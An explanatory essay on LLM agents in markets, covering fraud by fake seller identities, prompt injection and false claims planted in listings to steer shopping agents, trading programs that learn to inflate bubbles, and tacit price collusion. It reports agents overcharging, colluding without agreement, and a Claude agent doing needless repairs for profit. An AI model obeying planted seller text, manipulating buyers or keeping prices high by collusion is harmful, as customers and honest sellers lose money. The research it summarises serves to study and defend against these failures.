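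In one version with verifiability, Claude saw 300 records of human buyers' choices before setting its prices. It charged 4 and 8, with equal margins, and attracted about as many buyers as human sellers did. It then did the small repair every time, although an honest repair would have earned it just as much. Customers can therefore lose to an agent like this even if they read its margins correctly.

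Erlei let human sellers hand their decisions to Claude, and most of them did. When sellers could also choose Claude's goal, the most popular choices were the seller's own payoff and the total payoff. About a fifth chose fairness.

Buyers chose very differently when they could see the sellers' goals. With no rule to protect them, 66% of buyers visited a seller when the goals were hidden and 80% when they were visible. The share who chose a self-interested agent fell from 53% to 11%, and the share who chose one with the total-payoff goal rose from 20% to 58%. Income rose from 52% to 74% of the maximum. The total-payoff agents charged 4 and 8, so they made 2 on every honest repair and avoided the losses of their GPT-5.1 counterparts.

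A human mechanic can't easily make this kind of promise because his intentions aren't written down, whereas an agent's instructions are, at least in part. But sellers in the experiment earned most when their agents were self-interested and buyers couldn't see it, so few would disclose their agents' goals unless honest rivals were winning their customers. The sellers also didn't know that buyers might see the goals they chose, and the experiment guaranteed that the disclosed goal was the real one. A real garage could publish one prompt and run another, so buyers would need someone they trusted to check.

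## Manipulation through false identities and planted text

Buyers who can't check quality rely on ratings, reviews, product descriptions and prices. A seller who can falsify these signals can profit without offering anything better. Language models make this easier, because one operator can run many shops that sound different, and a trick that fools one buyer's model may fool every buyer who uses the same model. In experiments, LLM buyers avoided most fraudulent sellers, but text planted in business descriptions sometimes diverted every sale from honest sellers.

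### Ratings and the market for lemons

Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* explains why buyers need such signals. The earlier used-car example, in which the good cars went unsold, follows his argument. Ratings can help those cars sell, because a buyer may pay the full price of a good car if past customers confirm that the seller describes cars honestly.

Ratings deter fraud only if a bad rating hurts the seller. Suppose a seller makes an extra $20 by cheating a customer and can cheat five customers before bad ratings drive the rest away. The seller then makes $100 from fraud on each account. If a new account costs $1, the seller can start again. If the platform demands a $150 deposit and keeps it when a seller cheats, the seller loses $50 on each account. Honest sellers get the deposit back.

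When one operator runs several accounts that appear independent, computer scientists call them Sybil identities, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. A person with nine fake shops needs nine sets of listings that don't sound alike, and a language model can write them for almost nothing. The cost of the accounts depends on the platform, and false identities are still expensive on a marketplace that checks passports or bank details.

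### Nine fake car sellers

Karten and colleagues, who ran the price-war experiment, also built a used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers, all LLM agents. In each of 50 rounds, a buyer sees up to five listings, each with a description, a price and the seller's rating, and can buy one car or none. Buyers remember their last ten purchases but can't recognise a seller by name.

One operator controls three, six or nine of the sellers. All its cars are in poor condition and worth $5,000 to a buyer, but it advertises them as better. It writes the listings in five different styles so that they look unrelated. A car in good condition normally costs between $27,500 and $40,000, so a buyer who pays $30,000 for one of these misrepresented cars loses $25,000.

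After each purchase, the buyer can upvote or downvote the seller, and a seller's rating is the share of upvotes in its last ten votes. When a false seller's rating falls below 0.3, the operator closes the account and opens a new one with a starting rating of 0.8.

With three false sellers, the operator took less than 5% of the market's revenue. With nine, it took between 10% and 17%, and buyers run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 fell for more of its listings than those run by Gemini 3 Flash. The buyers did fairly well, although Karten and colleagues present the result as a failure. The operator ran 75% of the sellers, so it would have taken about 75% of the revenue if buyers had chosen at random and prices had been similar.

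The larger cost may have been lost trade. Buyers made about ten bids a round when there were three false sellers and only six when there were nine. Part of the reason is that some buyers had no honest car to choose from. If each seller lists one car and nine sellers are false, the chance that all five listings a buyer sees are fraudulent is:

9/12 × 8/11 × 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 ≈ 16%

That would reduce ten bids to about 8.4. The rest of the drop suggests that buyers also turned down cars from honest sellers. Honest sellers can therefore lose business even when buyers spot most of the frauds, much as in Akerlof's argument.

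Honest sellers' ratings stayed near perfect, while the false sellers' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Karten and colleagues found that buyers did not use this difference consistently. A buyer who refused every seller rated below 0.7 would have avoided most discredited accounts but not their replacements, which start at 0.8. A rule strict enough to exclude the replacements would also shut out honest newcomers.

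A real operator could be harder to beat. This one kept each account until its rating fell below 0.3, by which time many buyers were probably avoiding it. It also left the voting to its customers, whereas a real operator could have its false identities buy from each other and upvote the sales. Suppose a platform charges 5% commission and the operator sells a $5,000 car for $30,000. Four fake sales at the same price, each with an upvote, would keep the rating at 0.8 despite the victim's downvote. The commission on all five sales would be $7,500, far less than the $25,000 gained from the fraud.

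The experiment has no human buyers for comparison. Karten and colleagues designed the operator to cheat, so the experiment tests how well agents resist fraud but not whether they would choose to commit it.

### What a sceptical buyer achieved

Karten and colleagues gave some buyers a more sceptical prompt. It warned that some sellers lie, listed normal prices for each condition, and told buyers to weigh the description against the seller's rating and their own past purchases. With six false sellers and Gemini buyers, the prompt reduced the operator's share of revenue by about 30%, which would turn a 10% share into 7%. The level of trade barely changed. Buyers had been losing heavily on average and now almost broke even, which is still no better than not buying a car at all.

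They also trained Qwen 3.5 9B, the model from their price-war training, to be a better buyer. It detected 92% of the false sellers, up from 88% before training, so it already had most of this ability. But it bought from honest sellers only 17% to 33% of the time.

### Text written for shopping agents

Sellers can also manipulate agents through the text of a listing. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated markets for Mexican food and building contractors, with LLM agents acting for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves a certain dish and has live music, ask several restaurants about their menus and prices, and pay the cheapest suitable one.

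Some businesses put false awards, invented customer praise or scare stories about rivals in their descriptions. Others used prompt injection, which is text disguised as instructions to the agent. This can work because a model receives its operator's instructions and the seller's text together and may mistake one for the other. The table shows how often customers' agents paid the manipulators.

| Customer's model | Result |
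|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect from any kind of manipulation |
| GPT-4.1 | Usually less than a third of payments went to manipulators |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Usually less than a third, but roughly half after the strongest prompt injection in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B | Prompt injection often took every payment, and ordinary persuasion also worked, especially on the last two |

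Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted false text, but in some conditions it and GPT-4o accepted the first offer they received every time. Even in the least extreme result, GPT-4.1 in the contractor market accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. A business can exploit this bias by answering fastest. False identities would also help, because an operator running nine out of ten equally fast businesses would make the first offer 90% of the time. Neither experiment tested whether false identities could exploit this bias.

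Customers also did worse when they had more businesses to choose from. When a search returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. An operator that floods a market with listings could therefore harm customers even if every description were true.

### False facts are harder to ignore than false instructions

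Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in a seller's text, but an agent needs the seller's facts to choose a product. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) tested this with Google's system for agent payments, in which the customer's side signs each order electronically. The signature proves that nobody altered the order, but not that the agent had good reasons for it. If a merchant falsely claims that the cheaper product is unavailable, it is sensible for the agent to buy the more expensive one.

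False claims like this worked on models that resisted planted instructions. One attack in the study succeeded in 56% of attempts against a version of Flash-Lite, Google's small model. Newer versions weren't always safer. Attacks succeeded 73% of the time against the general release of one model, compared with 23% against its preview.

Exaggeration can work even when the agent can see the cheaper product. In one *AgentLAB* (2026) example, an agent meant to be frugal saw a price of $13.71 but bought a $49.99 sports shirt after reading planted text that praised premium products. The manipulator does not have to own the shop. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) tests agents with a planted customer review that recommends a rival product, so the honest merchant loses the sale on its own page.

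Other tricks change the order itself. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed to stop in 90% of the scored tests where the price changed before checkout, and in 27% of those where the shop added items to the cart. GPT-5.1 ignored pop-ups and banners but consistently missed the price changes. These failures look easy to fix, because conventional software can compare the price at checkout with the price on the product page.

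### One model, many customers

A trick that fools one person in ten wins a seller about a tenth of the customers who see it. If all the customers use the same model, the result is closer to all or nothing, and the seller can practise on the model beforehand. Suppose a seller tries 20 versions of a product description, each with an independent 10% chance of fooling the model:

chance that at least one works = 1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

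The seller then publishes only the version that worked. The true chance of success is probably lower, since a model that resists one version will often resist similar ones. Customers also give their agents different instructions, and the same model can respond differently on another day. But a seller can't test versions on human customers without some of them noticing.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that shopping agents concentrated their purchases on a few products and that a model update could shift those purchases to other products. Investment advice from LLMs may be just as uniform. Klement, in *The downside of AI for investment analysis*, describes a study in which the finance professor Andrew Lo and colleagues gave seven models 64 scenarios about a stock. The more capable models gave more similar answers across the scenarios. Agents like these could all make the same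 mistake, but a model whose answer barely changes with new information should be harder to mislead with false news.

### Are people easier or harder to fool?

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab varied the order, prices and ratings of products and added short persuasive messages, and found agents far more susceptible than people to all of these. The effects of order and of the messages are clearer signs of weakness, since a good shopper should respond to prices and ratings. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2026) tested web agents on 700 tasks on pages with manipulative designs and also found them easy to steer.

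Research described in Harvard Business Review (2026) tested eight common promotional tactics on four models and found that only product ratings consistently influenced the models the way they influence people. Scarcity claims and crossed-out prices had inconsistent or even negative effects. Sellers may therefore have to learn new ways to manipulate each model, which would take more work than it first appears.

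Fake reviews are the closest human counterpart to the false car sellers. In *Fake It Till You Make It* (2016), Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas reported that Yelp's filter treated about 16% of restaurant reviews as suspicious. Restaurants were more likely to fake praise when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and more likely to receive fake criticism when they faced more competition. Competition therefore encouraged this kind of fraud well before agents could write reviews. The 16% can't be compared with the car operator's 10–17% of revenue, because it counts suspicious reviews, not the sales they won. Yelp's filter must also miss some fake reviews and flag some real ones.

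### Traders who exploit trend followers

In financial markets, the price itself is a signal that someone can falsify. Trend followers, also called positive-feedback investors, buy after a price has risen and sell after it has fallen. *The price dynamics of common trading strategies* gives a simple version of their rule:

next position = c × (current price − earlier price)

The number c sets how strongly they react. Suppose a share is worth $100 and good news known only to a few speculators raises its value to $105. The speculators buy until the price reaches $110, paying an average of $105 per share. Trend followers notice the rise and buy half as many shares, which pushes the price to $115. The speculators then sell everything. If selling a share lowers the price as much as buying one raised it, the price falls to $105 and the speculators receive an average of $110 per share.

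The speculators made $5 a share. If they had stopped buying when the price reached $105, they would have made $2.50 a share on half as many shares, a quarter of the profit. The trend followers paid an average of $112.50 for shares worth $105.

Trading programs can discover this scheme by themselves. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes simulations he ran with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. The traders were Q-learning programs rather than LLMs. Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of the profit it expects from each action in each situation. Programs that could also plan ahead learned to respond to good news by buying together, pushing the price too high and then selling, although they did not communicate and nobody had programmed the scheme. Simpler programs that only reacted to past results did not trade this way.

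Coordination is harder than the example suggests, for two reasons that Dou (2026) identifies in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*. Once the price is at $115, the first speculator to sell gets nearly $115 and the last gets about $105, so each has a reason to sell early. And if someone spoils the plan before the price has risen far, the others have little way to punish them. The programs overcame both obstacles by learning to change their trading when the price crossed certain thresholds. They settled on creating bubbles when trend following was strong.

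Goldstein argues that such results should carry over to real markets, because a program doesn't distinguish an experiment from a real market. That removes one common objection to laboratory evidence. But real trend followers may change their strategy or run out of money, so a scheme that works in a simulation might not stay profitable for long.

It is also unclear whether LLM agents would behave like these programs. In *Ex Machina*, a simulation of investors deciding when to withdraw from a mutual fund, Q-learning investors coordinated with each other, while LLM investors held more varied beliefs and coordinated less well. LLM agents may be more likely to be the victims, because the LLM traders in Ouyang and Sui's asset markets expected rising prices to keep rising, the habit that the speculators exploit.

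People have long run similar schemes, called pump-and-dumps. Manipulators buy a share, push up its price by trading or by spreading promotional claims, and sell to the investors they have attracted. According to *Dynamical Models of Stock Prices Based on Technical Trading Rules Part I* (2014), manipulation is illegal in all stock markets but common in almost all of them.

In *Who Falls Prey to the Wolf of Wall Street?* (2017), Christian Leuz and colleagues matched 421 pump-and-dump schemes with the trading records of more than 110,000 customers of a German bank. Nearly 6% of active investors had bought into at least one scheme, and their average loss was nearly 30%. Those schemes relied on promoting shares to the public. The programs in the simulations needed only to trade, so a regulator looking for false statements or messages between conspirators would find neither.

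Field evidence on AI and market hype is still indirect. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied posts written with AI on two investment sites. On WallStreetBets, a forum known for speculative bets, these posts tended to follow surges of buying by small investors and to precede heavier trading and larger price swings. On Seeking Alpha, which publishes longer analysis, the optimism of AI-assisted posts predicted higher returns. The WallStreetBets pattern could come from manipulators using AI to prolong a rise, or from enthusiasts using AI to write about a share they have just bought.

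## Prices above the competitive level without an agreement

Sellers can also overcharge customers without deceiving anyone. When LLM agents repeatedly set prices against each other, many end up charging well above the competitive price, even though nobody tells them to cooperate and they can't exchange messages. Economists call this tacit collusion if sellers keep prices up because each expects its rivals to punish a cut, and not merely because they have failed to find a more profitable price.

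### The standard pricing game

Most of these experiments use a simulated market that the economist Emilio Calvano and his colleagues used in 2020 to study older pricing programs. Each seller has a product that costs 1 to make. All sellers set their prices at the same time, and each then gets this share of the customers:

share = e^((2 − own price) ÷ 0.25) ÷ [1 + sum of e^((2 − price) ÷ 0.25) over all sellers]

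The 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. The products differ slightly, so a seller that cuts its price attracts many, but not all, of its rivals' customers. A number smaller than 0.25 would make customers switch more readily. Each seller's profit is its price minus 1, multiplied by its share.

| Prices of two sellers | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit | Customers who buy nothing |
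|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 (competitive price) | 0.223 | 0.223 | 6% |
| Both charge 1.92 (monopoly price) | 0.337 | 0.337 | 27% |
| The first charges 1.66, the second 1.92 | 0.412 | 0.200 | 16% |

The last row shows how much a seller can gain by cheating. If the second seller charges 1.92, the first earns the most by charging 1.66, which adds 0.075 to its profit in that period. But if the second seller responds by charging 1.47 from then on, the first loses 0.114 in every later period. The price cut therefore pays only if the first seller values next period's profit at less than about 40% of today's.

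With two sellers, the scale from competitive to monopoly profit becomes:

profit index = (profit − 0.223) ÷ (0.337 − 0.223)

A small price rise can produce a large index. If both sellers charge 1.62, which is 10% above the competitive price, they earn about half of the extra profit that a monopoly would. The index falls again above the monopoly price because too many customers leave. A low index can therefore mean either that sellers compete or that they charge so much that hardly anyone buys.

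### From petrol stations to language models

Calvano's group filled this market with Q-learning programs, the trial-and-error learners that produced bubbles in the trading simulations. *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (Schildknecht, 2026) repeated the experiment and confirmed that the programs capture 70% to 90% of the extra profit.

It was unclear how much this mattered for real shops, because the programs learn so slowly. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, trained similar programs until their preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. A shop that changed its price once a day would need more than 270 years to go through that many periods. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, notes that some economists also suspect the programs charge too much because they explored too little.

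According to Lee, Stephanie Assad and colleagues found evidence in a real market, German petrol stations, where profit margins rose when both stations in a local pair had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This pattern fits collusion better than software merely helping a station find a better price, since a lone adopter should have gained from that too.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) was the first study to put language models into Calvano's market. Two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods. Each saw the last 100 periods of prices along with its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents did not know the demand formula or that their rival was software.

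Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. The first also told the agent not to take actions that undermine profitability. The second suggested trying risky or aggressive options and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level in 21 runs each. The first led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to near-monopoly profits. When asked, agents with the first prompt also answered that undercutting sells more, so the second prompt probably changed the emphasis without adding new information.

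The agents' notes also influenced prices. Fish and colleagues rewound their simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, which raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Notes about avoiding price wars are therefore one cause of the high prices, although each change is only about 4% of the monopoly's markup over cost. Fish and colleagues report that their main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

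### Some models collude, others just overcharge

Lee tested the cheapest model from each of four companies, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Four copies of a model competed for 200 periods, and Lee repeated this 20 times. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

| Model | Average price | Profit index | Markets where prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
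| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |

The GPT agents charged the most and earned the least. Their notes contained no profit calculations, only plans to stay close to the other sellers' prices, and prices across the market usually drifted above the monopoly level. Under a cartel, customers would have paid less and the sellers would have earned more.

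The Claude and Gemini results look more like collusion, but the opening prices give a reason to doubt this. Every Claude agent began at 2.50 and every Gemini agent at 3.00. Lee had told the agents that prices must be between 0 and 5, so Claude may have picked the middle of the range. Both models adjusted their prices for about 30 periods and then mostly stopped. Four Gemini markets settled at 3.00, where each seller earns less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents described this outcome as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

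An agent that was good at colluding would have lowered its price to 2.05. These agents seem to have settled on a price because it was stable, whether or not it was profitable. If so, a lower price limit in the prompt might have led to lower prices throughout, but Lee used the same limit in every market. Fish and colleagues reduced this problem by varying the unit of currency.

The difference between colluding and overcharging also matters for a result by Keppo's group. Two copies of their main model, a 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, settled at an average price of 1.80, or 22% above the competitive price. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini settled at 2.31, or 57% above it. This higher price harmed customers more but hardly benefited the sellers, so it isn't a sign of stronger collusion. At 2.31, more than 60% of customers buy nothing and each seller earns about 0.239, which gives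 a profit index of only 0.14, compared with 0.91 for the DeepSeek agents.

### More sellers

Collusion should be harder with more sellers, because a seller that cuts its price can take customers from all the others. With two sellers, the best cut from the monopoly price raises the seller's profit by about 22%. Lee calculates that with four sellers, a cut from 2.05 to 1.50 raises the seller's profit from 0.20 to 0.34, or by about 70%.

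Keppo and colleagues tested this with two to five copies of the DeepSeek model and ran each market ten times. They report prices 11% above the competitive level with four sellers and 3% above it with five. However, they compared every market with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, although the competitive price falls as the number of sellers grows. The table compares the results with the correct competitive price for each market. Its profit index assumes that all the sellers charged the price shown.

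| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Agents' price | Reported increase | Corrected increase | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 0.36 |

Prices were lower in markets with four or five sellers than in markets with three, as theory predicts, but they were still noticeably above the competitive level. The figure for five sellers is probably too low, because those markets never settled and Keppo and colleagues therefore recorded only the lowest of the five prices.

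Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price on average. This may have been luck, since the monopoly price in that market is 2.00, a round number that agents could easily settle on without calculating anything.

The choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the number of sellers. Lee's four Claude agents collected 79% of the extra monopoly profit, while the four DeepSeek agents in the same market collected 24%.

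### Different agents in one market

Competing shops may well use different models, so Lee also ran markets with two copies each of two models, and one market with all four models. The last column gives the average index of the markets in which each model competed only with itself.

| Sellers | Profit index | Average of the models on their own |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
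| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek and GPT | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Gemini agents set the highest opening prices and helped keep prices high in their markets, whereas most other mixtures of models were less profitable than the average for their component models. The market with all four models had an average price of 1.41, close to the competitive price of 1.33. Chance could explain most of the individual differences, since after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, only the result for all four models remained statistically significant, and only in one of two tests.

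The agents that kept prices high did not profit most from them. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, the Gemini agents charged an average of 1.85 and had an index of 0.59, while the DeepSeek agents charged 1.79 and had an index of 0.87. A merchant who picks a pricing agent for its profits would choose DeepSeek, but if every merchant chose it, the high prices that made it profitable would probably disappear.

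Keppo and colleagues prompted patient agents to value next period's profit at 95% of today's and impatient agents to ignore it. Two impatient agents charged the competitive price of 1.47, and a patient agent paired with an impatient one charged 1.62 on average. Part of that increase requires no collusion, because if one seller holds its price at 1.65, the other maximizes today's profit by charging about 1.55.

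Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience weaken collusion, and say that GPT-5 mini shows the same pattern. With that model, replacing one patient agent with an impatient one lowered the average price from 2.31 to 2.00, which benefited customers. But 2.00 is much closer to the monopoly price, so if both sellers charged the average, they would have gained too, with the profit index rising from 0.14 to about 0.96.

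Model size made little difference to prices. The DeepSeek model and a version less than half its size charged 1.78 on average, although they took 458 periods to settle instead of 195. When the larger model faced a Q-learning program, prices never settled, and the lower of the two prices was between 2% and 8% above the competitive level. The Q-learning program kept changing its price, and the LLM agent could not establish a stable arrangement with it.

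A very simple program can lead an LLM agent to higher prices than Q-learning does. Bichler and colleagues paired an LLM agent with a rule that raises its price by one step after a sale and lowers it by one step otherwise. From the third period, the agent matched the rule's price. The two then split the customers, so the rule kept making sales and raising its price, and the agent followed. They reached the highest allowed price in period 21 and stayed there.

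Mixing models from different companies does not reliably prevent collusion. In an experiment that Lee describes, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) paired models from OpenAI, xAI and Google in a market where sellers choose quantities. Mixed pairs colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

### What agents see and what they are told

Bichler's group identified an agent's view of the market as important, and its effect on prices is large. In the standard market with two sellers, agents charged about the monopoly price when they could see every past price. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the gap above the competitive price, and so did replacing the full history with a summary. When the agents had only summaries of their own results and changed their strategy once every 50 periods, their prices were just 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Each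 figure is an average of five runs that varied widely, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact sizes.

Prices also stayed high in the group's stricter market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Each unit cost sellers 0.10, and customers would pay up to 0.36. Agents that saw the full history left customers 15% of the gains from trade, which implies an average price of about 0.32. At that price, either of two sellers could have nearly doubled its profit by charging a cent less than the other. Agents that worked from summaries left customers 95% of the gains.

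Keppo and colleagues hid past prices from only one of the two agents, and the average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58. They argue that an agent can't punish a price cut it can't see. That is true in their theoretical model, but the agent in the experiment could have inferred a price cut from its own sales. Demand had no random element, so if the agent kept its price the same and sold less, its rival must have cut its price. The agent apparently didn't use this information, though a more capable one might. GPT-5 mini still charged 2.09 on average when one agent could not see its rival's prices.

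In the same study, an instruction not to collude cut the average price of two patient GPT-5 mini agents from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. Two competing sellers in this market should charge 1.47, so the agents had not learned to compete normally. At 1.04 each seller earns about 0.022, a tenth of the competitive profit, so few merchants would use this instruction voluntarily.

The instruction may not work elsewhere, either. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used the same model, among others, and found that a prompt forbidding collusion did not reduce it. The difference may be due to the market, since their agents chose quantities instead of prices, or to the wording of the prompt. The language of the prompt can also matter. Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Smart Agent Based Modelling with LLMs*, got different outcomes from simulations in English and Portuguese, although prices settled above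 the competitive level.

Asking the model about its intentions is no safeguard either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether its pricing help would lead to collusion, it replied that it would not help anyone collude or form a cartel. Yet GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT, had kept prices high in their experiment. The answer may have been true of open requests to fix prices, but a merchant who relied on it would still have overcharged customers.

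### Dividing a market

Sellers can avoid competing on price by staying out of each other's markets. Lin and colleagues (2024), whose experiment Lee also describes, let two LLM agents choose how much of each of two products to make. Each agent could make one of the products more cheaply than its rival. Without communicating, each gradually withdrew from the product that the other made more cheaply.

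Two firms can each earn more by specializing in different products than by competing in both. Suppose the price of each product is 100 minus the total quantity for sale. One firm can make a unit of the first product for 40 and the other for 50, and the costs are reversed for the second. If the firms compete in both products, each product's price is about 63 and each firm earns about 722 in total. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, the prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 900.

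Some of the extra profit comes from lower production costs, because the lower-cost producer now makes everything. A firm may also leave a market without colluding, because its costs are too high to compete there. Specialisation is evidence of collusion only when a firm gives up sales that would have been profitable, so researchers need to compare the agents' quantities with the competitive quantities.

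In most of these experiments, agents could influence each other only through their prices or output. Agents that can talk may find collusion easier. Fish and colleagues mention a recent experiment by Andon Labs, a company whose Vending-Bench tests AI models as business operators. The agents in that experiment had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

### People and cartels

People find tacit collusion difficult when there are several sellers. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler ran laboratory markets in which people chose how much to sell. Pairs of sellers sometimes kept the price up by selling less, but groups of four rarely did.

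By that standard, four Claude agents with an index of 0.79 are unusually good at keeping prices high. The comparison is loose, because people in that experiment chose quantities instead of prices and had less time to learn than agents that play hundreds of periods. None of the LLM experiments above tested people in the same market as the agents. The results for DeepSeek and GPT agents in Lee's markets also show that any claim about agents in general would be too strong.

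Managers differ in a similar way. Han, Huffman and Liu (2024), as described by Fish and colleagues, found that managers with strong cognitive skills preferred to maintain high prices. Those with weaker skills preferred to undercut competitors and overestimated how profitable this would be. They also got into more price wars and earned less. If a merchant with weaker skills hands pricing to an agent that avoids price wars, customers could pay more even if the agent is no more inclined to collude than the average skilled manager.

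Known cartels usually relied on communication. In the 1990s, for example, producers of the animal-feed additive lysine met in hotel rooms to agree on prices and sales volumes while the FBI secretly filmed them. Court cases make such meetings look more important than they are, because competition law generally requires an agreement, so firms that keep prices high without communicating rarely end up in court. Still, executives risk prison by meeting, and they would have little reason to meet if they could get the same result by watching each other's prices.

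Cartel members need to discuss, among other things, why a price has changed. A firm may charge less because its costs have fallen or it has old stock to clear, and rivals that mistake this for cheating could start a price war. Costs and demand never change in the standard pricing game, so most of these misunderstandings can't arise. Fish and colleagues added random noise and report that their agents still kept prices high, but their market remained much simpler than those in which cartels have felt the need to meet.

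## Whether agents punish a rival that cuts its price

High prices amount to tacit collusion only if sellers expect their rivals to punish a price cut. Economists call a rival's response "enforcement" if it makes the cut unprofitable. Without enforcement, high prices last only until one seller tries a lower price. Researchers have tested some LLM agents for enforcement. A few do enforce high prices, but most ignore price cuts or react no more than an ordinary competitor would, even when their prices look like a cartel's.

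### What a price cut gains and costs

In the standard market with two sellers, each earns 0.337 a period at the monopoly price of 1.92. If one cuts its price by 10% for one period, it takes customers from the other and its profit rises to about 0.406. The table shows how the other seller's reaction affects the total. In the first three rows, the seller that made the cut goes back to 1.92 in the second period.

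| Other seller's reaction in the second period | Gain in first period | Change in second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps charging 1.92 | +0.069 | 0 | +0.069 |
| Lowers its price by 40% of the cut | +0.069 | −0.039 | +0.030 |
| Copies the whole cut | +0.069 | −0.100 | −0.031 |
| Both charge the competitive price | +0.069 | −0.115 | −0.046 |

The second row roughly matches the behavior of a seller that cares only about today's profit. When a rival cuts its price, the most profitable reply is usually a somewhat lower price, so some reaction is normal competition. Matching the cut in full goes further and makes the cut unprofitable. Charging the competitive price for one period does the same if the seller that made the cut values next period's profit at more than about 60% of today's (0.069 ÷ 0.115).

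The other seller also loses nothing by copying the price cut. If its rival has already gone back to 1.92, the copier earns 0.406 instead of 0.337. In a price war, each period in which both sellers charge the competitive price reduces the punisher's profit by 0.115 too, so an agent that learns from its profits should learn to copy much more easily than to fight a price war.

### What prices and written plans reveal

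Fish and colleagues checked the records of their GPT-4 markets for signs that agents punished price cuts. On average, an agent followed its rival's price changes, both up and down, and the effect faded over several periods. The effect was stronger with the prompt that had led to higher prices. They also searched 88,419 sentences from the agents' plans. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Sentences like these raised prices when the researchers planted them in an agent's notes, as described earlier.

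An agent can decide against a price cut to avoid a price war that its rival would never have started. Prices also move together when sellers maximise only their current profit.

Tran and Yu (2026) show in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that that movement can be misleading evidence of punishment. They told gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to maximise the current period's profit and ignore the future, which left it no reason to punish. When its rival's previous price was 1.00 lower, its own price still tended to be 0.21 lower. The same calculation had given 0.10 for GPT-4. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) applies analyses like those of Fish's group to its own experiments, so the problem could affect more than one study.

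The two groups also define "collusion" differently. Fish and colleagues define it broadly to include any high prices that learning algorithms reach without being designed to, while Tran and Yu reserve the word for high prices that somebody enforces. Customers pay the same in both cases, at least at first. The difference appears when a merchant cuts its price, because the cut is profitable if nobody reacts but fails if the rival responds strongly.

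### Forcing an agent to cheat

To test whether agents punish a rival's price cut, Tran and Yu force one agent to cut its price. Suppose two agents have settled at 1.81. The researchers copy the whole market, including each agent's history and notes, and in the copy they set one agent's price to 1.63 for a single period. Both versions use the same random numbers, so the other agent should behave differently only because of the cut. If it then charges 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original, its response is scored as 1, meaning it matched the full cut.

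They compare this response with that of a seller maximising today's profit, whose response is about 0.4 at most of these prices. They also add up the profit that the forced cut gains or loses over the next several periods.

The comparison is very precise for models that the researchers run themselves. When they copied a market without forcing a price cut, answers in the original and the copy were identical 94% to 98% of the time. OpenAI's service reproduces random choices only approximately, and answers there matched 23% to 45% of the time. This makes the results for OpenAI's commercial models noisier but shouldn't bias them.

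Changing the currency reveals which agents follow a fixed rule. If every cost and value is ten times as large, the competitive price rises from 1.47 to 14.73, and an agent that understands its market will charge about ten times as much. An agent that always adds 0.50 to its cost will charge 10.50. Tran and Yu also ran agents that had no reason to collude, such as the one that ignored the future. If these agents behave like the others, concern for future profit can't explain their behaviour.

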